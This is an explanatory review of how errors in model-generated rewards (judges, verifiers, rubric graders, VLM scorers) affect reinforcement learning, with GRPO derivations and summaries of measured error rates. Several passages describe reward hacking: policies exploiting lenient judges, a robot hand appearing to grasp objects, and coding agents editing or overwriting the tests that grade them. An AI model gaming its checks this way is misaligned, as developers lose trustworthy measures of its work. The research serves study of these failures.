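# Reward noise and reward misspecification in reinforcement learning from foundation-model feedback

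## How a foundation model's judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The rule that picks the actions, called the policy, gives every possible action a probability in each situation. For most of the field's history, a programmer wrote the reward by hand or a game supplied it as its score. In much of today's training, the reward comes from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on text, images or both, which developers use to judge what the policy did. Some of those judgements are wrong, and researchers disagree about how much harm the errors do.

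*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The policy switches the heater at random at first, but over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because that earns more reward than heating it when it is warm. The reward is the policy's only information about what the designer wants, so if the sensor used to compute it read five degrees too high, the same training would just as reliably keep the room at 65°F.

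With a language model the set-up is usually simpler. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and one reward covers the whole answer. The training step is a policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$, which sets the sign and size of the move, is the reward minus a baseline, roughly the reward the policy normally gets on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The answer's real quality enters the formula only through $A$.

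### Where the number comes from

Some goals are hard to write as a formula, and human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Developers have found several ways to turn the model's judgement into a numerical reward.

The classic route for language models runs through comparisons. A labeller looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that account for the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

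$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the labeller picks each with probability one half. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being picked when the gap is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Training fits the scores $r$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs of chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it.

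The formula assumes that a labeller picks the worse answer only by chance, and does so less often as the gap in quality widens. A labeller who always favours the longer answer breaks this assumption, and the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

At first, people did the labelling. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with labels from a model. Its developers wrote a short list of principles. A feedback model received a prompt, two answers and some of these principles, then selected answer (A) or (B). The rest of the pipeline stayed the same. The paper also named the wider practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

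A judge, meaning a language model that grades answers, can also score each one directly, with no separate reward model in between. Developers usually give it a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

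where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. One rubric that Lambert reprints belongs to a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It has hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles, such as language that stimulates curiosity. The judge can count artifacts with little room for error. Whether the language stimulates curiosity is another matter, and both verdicts end up in the same sum.

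The judge does not need to be large. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised a policy's rubric score on a set of science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that generates its verdicts as text raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. These scores measure how well the policy learned to satisfy rubrics, which may or may not mean that its scientific answers improved.

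Robots and game-playing agents produce images rather than the text a chatbot produces, so the judge is a vision-language model (VLM). In the simplest version, a network such as CLIP maps images and sentences into a shared space, and the reward is how close the current camera image is to a sentence describing the goal. Other systems prompt a VLM to judge whether the task succeeded, or which of two images is closer to the goal, and train a small reward model on the answers so that the VLM need not run at every step. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this work, points out that no judge, whatever its size, can recover information from an image that lacks it.

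A language model can also write the reward as a program. Eureka (2023) popularized this approach. It had a language model write several candidate reward programs, trained a policy with each, and gave the results back to the model, which wrote the next batch. A reward program takes little compute to run, and people can read it. But a mistake in it persists throughout training. If the model has confused the direction of an axis, the code still runs without an error and rewards the wrong movement at every step.

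Rewards for mathematics and programming mostly come from verifiers, which mark an answer right or wrong. The simplest verifiers follow a rule, such as comparing the final answer with a reference or running tests. Rules can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as a fraction where the reference has a decimal, so developers often have a language model decide whether the two answers match. The reward still looks objective because it is a 1 or a 0, but it now depends on a model's judgement.

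As of 2026, much of language-model training relies on verifiers and rubric judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its open-weight models, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with rubrics and a judge that reasons before it scores. The policy itself is the judge, and DeepSeek trains its ability to do tasks and its ability to judge them together. The company reports that this makes scoring highly robust, but the judge probably shares any gaps in the policy's understanding.

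Training often combines a model's scores with rewards computed by code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the average times five. For part of the data, code also checks the prediction and gives a reward of either 0 or 25. The developers describe this check as an anchor against reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward through errors in the scoring without completing the task. They also remove the policy's reasoning from what the judge reads, so that self-praise there cannot raise the score. In robotics, VLM scoring and model-written programs are both in current use, and the newest reward models estimate how far along a task is as well as whether it is finished. Constitutional AI and Eureka are now older methods, but newer methods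 based on them are widely used.

### One wrong mark among four answers

DeepSeek and many others train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the policy's own answers. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the reward source scores them, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

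$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m_G}{s_G}, \qquad m_G = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s_G^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - m_G)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $m_G$ the group's average and $s_G$ its standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, but the judge marks the first two as correct.

| Answer | Right? | Reward without error | Advantage | Reward from the judge | Advantage |
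|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The false reward makes the second answer more likely instead of less likely, and reinforces it exactly as much as the right one. It also affects the answers that the judge assessed accurately. The first loses over 40% of its advantage because the false reward raised the average it is compared with, and the third and fourth are penalised more heavily than they should be.

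The judge's errors do more harm on a problem the policy cannot solve yet. If all four answers are wrong and the judge rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the whole update comes from the judge's error. When only one answer in a group of $G$ is rewarded, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 in a group of sixteen. Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as Lambert notes, inflates advantages in lopsided groups. Some variants of GRPO omit the division, but the wrong answer would still get a positive advantage (0.75 in the group of four).

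Some errors cancel out. If a lenient judge adds half a point to every answer, the average also rises by half a point, so the advantages don't change. An error can do harm only if it affects some answers' scores more than others.

### The tie to the starting point

Many training runs add a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The objective is then

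$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. This problem has an exact solution. Writing the divergence out as an average puts both terms under one expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,]$. Now define

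$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

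Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer with reward 1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an answer with reward 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Because $r$ is whatever the judge returned, a mistaken reward changes an answer's probability as much as a correct reward of the same size. Real training only approaches this optimum, and many runs for reasoning models omit the penalty. Lambert attributes this partly to longer training and partly to rewards that had become less prone to over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while real quality stalls or falls.

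### Noise and misspecification

The true reward is the score the designer intends, which is rarely available during training. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The proxy reward can differ from the true reward in two ways.

Reward noise is error that, given the true reward, does not depend on what the policy did. For example, a judge that samples its verdicts might randomly flip one in ten, whatever the answer contains. Among answers of equal quality, no style benefits more from these flips than another, so the policy has nothing to learn from them. A common precaution, which Lambert mentions, is to set the judge's sampling temperature to zero so that its ratings vary less. However, a verdict that is wrong for a particular answer then tends to be wrong every time.

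Reward misspecification is a consistent gap between the reward and the intended goal, and it depends on the agent's behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using the approval of people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. A VLM scoring the same images would lack the same depth information, and *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* warns of nearly the same problem in telling a hand close to a cup from a hand holding it.

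Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, switching from human to foundation-model feedback reduces noise but increases bias. The rule is only approximate, and Casper and colleagues point out that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, so human error is not purely random.

On one view, the errors of a reasonably good judge act mostly like noise. They distort individual updates but average out over many thousands of answers, so the main effect is slower learning. On the other view, optimisation searches for high proxy reward and so finds, among other things, answers whose proxy reward exceeds their true reward. An error that was rare at the start may then become more common. Both views are consistent with the update rule above, but they differ on whether the policy can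 learn to produce whatever triggers the error. Some remedies change how the judgement enters the reward, for instance by using it as a hint alongside a more trustworthy signal. Others add reward models, in the hope that they do not all fail on the same answer, or change the policy's objective so that unfamiliar behaviour earns less reward. A remedy can also correct the judge's errors to make the reward more accurate.

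## The kinds of error in a model-made reward

Two verifiers with the same error rate can train a policy toward different behaviour. One might reject correct answers written as fractions, while the other accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly". Errors like these can differ in five ways: whether the error still depends on the behaviour when the true reward is held fixed, whether it accepts bad behaviour or rejects good behaviour, whether the policy can produce whatever triggers it, whether it becomes more common as the policy changes, and whether the verdict or the criterion behind it is wrong.

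### Random and systematic error

Take a verifier that outputs 1 or 0, and write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the reward it gives. Its false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers it rejects:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, use the name random error for reward noise, and require independence from the prompt $x$ as well as the answer $y$:

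$$P(\tilde r \neq r^* \mid x, y, r^*) = P(\tilde r \neq r^* \mid r^*)$$

The probability of a systematic error varies with $x$ and $y$. For example, it may be high when the answer contains a certain word or is close to the correct number. While the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training whatever the policy writes, the rate of systematic errors can change, because the policy can learn to write more or fewer of the answers that the verifier misjudges.

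When all errors are random, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is Youden's index, the share of good answers the verifier accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

Under a strict reading of the definition, few errors are random. A rule-based checker, or a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, errs as a fixed function of $x$ and $y$. Its errors can still act like random noise in training if the policy can't learn any feature that separates the misjudged answers from the rest. In practice, errors do cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measurement of checker failures across eight answers to the same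 prompt. The correlation within a group was 0.53, whereas independent errors would give about 0. Some of that correlation may come from the prompt's difficulty, which all eight answers share.

For judges that give graded scores, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score $s$ in a similar way:

$$s(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

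$B$ collects the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise.

When feedback takes the form of comparisons, an error is a wrong choice between two behaviours. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ as the probability that a labeller picks the worse of two recordings, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The noise is uniform if $N$ is constant and feature-dependent if $N$ varies with what the recordings contain.

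They then used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, as labellers. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the models chose wrongly in 45.8%, 7.0% and 0.8% of comparisons, from smallest to largest. On a task where a simulated robot arm moves a ball into a goal, the rates were 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The figures for the two larger models come from single runs. Most mistakes were on pairs of similar-looking images, and sometimes the goal hid the ball.

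The errors were systematic, but the CartPole agent still learned fairly well from the smallest model's labels, while uniform noise at the same rate ruined training. Confusing two nearly identical images does little harm because their true rewards are usually close.

A systematic error is dangerous when the policy can trigger it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if the trigger is the word "Certainly", any language model can write it. A wrong entry in an answer key is much harder to exploit, because the policy would have to guess which question has the wrong entry and what the entry says, and a successful guess would not help it on the next question. A systematic false negative instead gives the policy an incentive to avoid the trigger.

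### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi find four places where errors get into the reward.

The reference labels may be wrong. Among the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, the figure is 11%.

Software must also extract the final answer from the response before a checker can compare it with the reference. The choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to ten points. One audit gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of them.

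Errors can also come from the checker or judge itself. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance grew with the size of the answer.

Finally, the policy may have access to the check. A coding agent that can edit the tests can earn the reward without fixing the program.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of learning from human feedback into those of the feedback, the reward model and the policy. This division identifies the component that needs repair. Wrong labels are a feedback problem and need a different fix from a reward model that learns the wrong rule from good labels. When a prompted judge scores answers directly, the feedback and the reward model are the same component. The policy category includes failures that the five questions miss, because a policy can fail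 even if every reward in training was correct, for instance by behaving badly in situations that training never covered. But a developer who knows which component is at fault still doesn't know whether further training will make the error more common.

### Which way the errors go

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. A rule may fail to match 90° with $0.5\pi$, or 180 minutes with 3 hours. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They accepted 78% of correct answers on the hardest dataset and less than 60% on general science questions. GPT-4o labeled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample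 of 1,000.

Language-model verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a language model accepted a third of the wrong answers and a rule accepted none. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that trained reward models can err in either direction. The last column of the table is computed from the two rates.

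| Source of the reward | Task | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (reward model) | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (reward model) | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

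El Mansouri and colleagues tested the reward models on wrong answers they made by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. They also used a cut-off to convert each continuous score into a yes or no. A lower cut-off would make AceMath-7B-RM accept more answers, both right and wrong, so its low false-positive rate partly reflects the cut-off used.

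A judge can also fail almost completely on a small set of inputs with little effect on its average rates. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the response was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

Tests for computer programs usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover too few cases. An automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When a language model wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends more on what it examines and who built it than on the type of checker.

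Rubric judges also err mostly by accepting, though the best ones wrongly pass only slightly more criteria than they wrongly fail. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares several judges' verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical questions, GPT-5 wrongly passed 4.4% of criteria and wrongly failed 3.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and older model, wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%; on science questions, it wrongly passed 19.8% and wrongly failed 4.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37.1% of the medical criteria and wrongly failed only 1.0%. These are shares of all criteria, so the share of unmet criteria that were wrongly passed must be higher. They are not comparable with the table above, which gives shares of the wrong or right answers.

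They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, split among the three causes in nearly the same proportions. An answer that touches vaguely on many topics could cause all three kinds of error without any unusual trigger.

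Some criteria are hard for nearly any judge. *RubricEval* (2026) collected 3,486 checked judgements on single criteria. GPT-4o scored 55.97% on the hard subset, where guessing would score about 50%. The best of the 18 judges tested reached about 85%.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 VLMs grade 2,831 recordings of robots attempting tasks, on a scale of 1 to 5. People had verified the correct grades. The average error ran from 0.665 of a grade, for a model the researchers had trained for the purpose, to 1.607. GPT-5 averaged 0.811, but its error ranged from 0.283 to 1.366 depending on the collection of recordings. This variation is strong evidence of systematic error, but it doesn't show whether the grades were too high or too low, because the error measure treats both the same.

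### Rates that change with the policy

Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of answers, and a rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

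This is probably because weak models contradict themselves or make slips that a judge can catch. A strong model may overlook a case early on but reason consistently afterwards, so the wrong solution reads well. However, the comparison is between different models, so applying it to a single policy as it trains is an extrapolation.

False negatives depend more on the problem. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they may reject a correct solution to a hard problem because their own answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Huang and colleagues found a related weakness in rule-based checkers. The checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write.

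Some evidence also comes from within training runs. At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if all three frontier models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

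Some of that rise could happen without the judge becoming any easier to fool, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, most of the new credits it can still earn will be mistaken. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids this problem by counting all criteria, whether or not the credit is new. In its medical training runs, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed some answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. This happened on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria before training and on nearly half afterward.

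Gupta and Joshi treat drift during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. Egashira and colleagues produced it deliberately, using an arithmetic verifier they had altered to accept near misses. Its false-positive rate was close to 1 by about the fiftieth training step.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A judge can apply a criterion perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Let $c$ be the score that a faultless reader would give under the criterion as written. The total error then splits in two:

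$$\tilde r - r^* = (\tilde r - c) + (c - r^*)$$

A better judge reduces the error in the verdict (the first bracket) but not the error in the criterion (the second bracket).

In formal mathematics, for example, the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found vacuous benchmark statements, so a valid proof of them showed nothing. The split also depends on what the designer wants. A right answer reached by bad reasoning is a false positive if the goal was sound reasoning, but not an error if only the answer mattered.

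Rubrics are subject to both kinds of error. In the run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, frontier models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those that saw no rubric preferred the original model, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Length bias probably does not explain the preference for the original model, because language-model judges tend to favour long answers and criteria that reward completeness tend to produce them.

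This does not happen in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine, where two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model. The judges both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed in science.

### What Goodhart's law adds

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. These variants describe how selection affects an error, which a list of error types leaves out.

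Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect measure. Suppose the proxy is $M = G + \xi$, where the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed around zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth about 2. Selecting for a high $M$ still raises $G$, but by less than it raises $M$. This result depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scores, even in this simple model. All of this assumes that an answer gets the same error every time the judge scores it. If the error changes each time, a lucky score will probably not repeat.

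In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over ordinary behaviour but not over the unusual behaviour that heavy optimisation produces. This is one way a reward's error rate can drift during training, and testing the reward on the untrained policy's answers would not reveal it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a reward model scores a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

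Adversarial Goodhart means that the policy manipulates the measure. The same 2022 work described its models as too weak to do this. In 2026, Gupta and Joshi cited several experiments in which policies learned to overwrite the program that scored them.

The table below applies the five questions to eight concrete errors. Where nobody has measured how an error changes during training, the table gives the likely direction.

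| Error | Random or systematic? | Direction | Can the policy produce the trigger? | Change during training | Verdict or criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge flips one verdict in ten, whatever the answer | Random | Both | No | None | Verdict |
| A rule rejects "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours" | Systematic | Rejects good | Yes, but it gains by avoiding it | Falls if the policy learns the expected format | Verdict |
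| The answer key is wrong for one question | Systematic, tied to the prompt | Both | Rarely | Little | Criterion |
| A judge accepts a stock opening phrase with no solution | Systematic | Accepts bad | Yes | Rises | Verdict |
| A rubric judge passes an answer that meets half of a two-part criterion | Systematic | Accepts bad | Yes | Rises under a weak judge | Verdict |
| A rubric rewards completeness and leaves out accuracy | Systematic | Accepts bad | Yes | Rises | Criterion |
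| A VLM picks the worse of two similar images | Systematic | Either | Seldom to much effect | Unclear | Verdict |
| A coding agent edits the tests that grade it | Systematic | Accepts bad | Yes, if it has write access | Rises once the agent finds the edit | Neither, since the agent has replaced the check |

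## The view that noise mostly slows learning

The policy cannot exploit random reward errors, but they weaken the training signal. The case for tolerating imperfect rewards is that such errors do little else. This argument starts from a short calculation.

### How random errors shrink the signal

When errors are random, an answer earns $\rho^+ + J r^*$ on average, where $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is Youden's index, computed from the verifier's false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$. If the policy answers wrongly with probability $p$, a large group of answers has an average reward of $\rho^+ + J(1-p)$. Subtracting this baseline gives the expected advantage:

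$$(\rho^+ + J r^*) - \big(\rho^+ + J(1-p)\big) = J\,\big(r^* - (1-p)\big)$$

The constant $\rho^+$ cancels. A perfect verifier would give an advantage of $r^* - (1-p)$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$ without changing its direction. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, the advantage of a right answer then falls from 0.70 to 0.49, and the advantage of a wrong answer goes from −0.30 to −0.21.

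GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise then multiplies the gradient by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under a perfect verifier and $\tilde\sigma$ the one under the noisy verifier. In the example this factor is 0.69, close to $J$. For a policy that is right only 2% of the time, it is 0.31. Noise shrinks the gradient most on problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves.

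### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this scaling into an equation of motion. In its simplest form, a prompt has only good and bad answers, and $p$ is the probability of a bad one. A policy-gradient step changes the log-odds of a bad answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average advantages of bad and good answers. That difference is $-J/\sigma_r(p)$, where $\sigma_r(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$:

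$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts training steps. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the share has no tendency to change, and if $J$ is negative, it rises towards one. Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. The equation also implies that, regardless of noise, a policy that never produces a right answer stays at $p = 1$, because training has nothing to reinforce.

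Their rule of thumb is that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. Solving the equation shows that this holds only early in training. The table is for a policy that is initially wrong half the time and a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones ($J = 0.7$). Times are in units of $1/\eta$.

| Share of wrong answers falls to | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier | Slowdown |
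|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.2 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 20 | 52 | 2.6 times |
| 0.1% | 63 | 443 | 7 times |

The slowdown starts near a factor of $1/J$, or 1.4, and grows as training continues. Under a perfect verifier, rewards become nearly uniform as wrong answers get rarer, so dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the little remaining signal. A verifier that keeps rejecting 10% of right answers holds the standard deviation at 0.3 or more, which prevents this amplification. Noise may in principle only slow learning, but the last few points of accuracy can take longer to gain than anyone is willing to train.

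### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems. They checked the solutions with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

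| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. The two runs with $J = 0.3$ differ because false rewards did somewhat more damage than missed ones. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, with the noisy runs still behind, so the experiment supports the claim about direction much better than the claim that every run with positive $J$ reaches the same final performance.

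Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses on a set of basic Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and, with a set probability, inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Up to a 20% flip rate, the average validation reward stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890. It was 2.0 points lower than in the clean run at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty at 20% noise is larger than the effect, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

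They also kept the noise rate at 10% and varied which results flipped together. The best validation reward was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when single answers did and 0.854 when single test results did, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of its advantages, so if this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the clean one. A group whose answers are all wrong still produces no update when all its rewards flip, whereas flipping a single verdict in that group produces an update that is entirely error.

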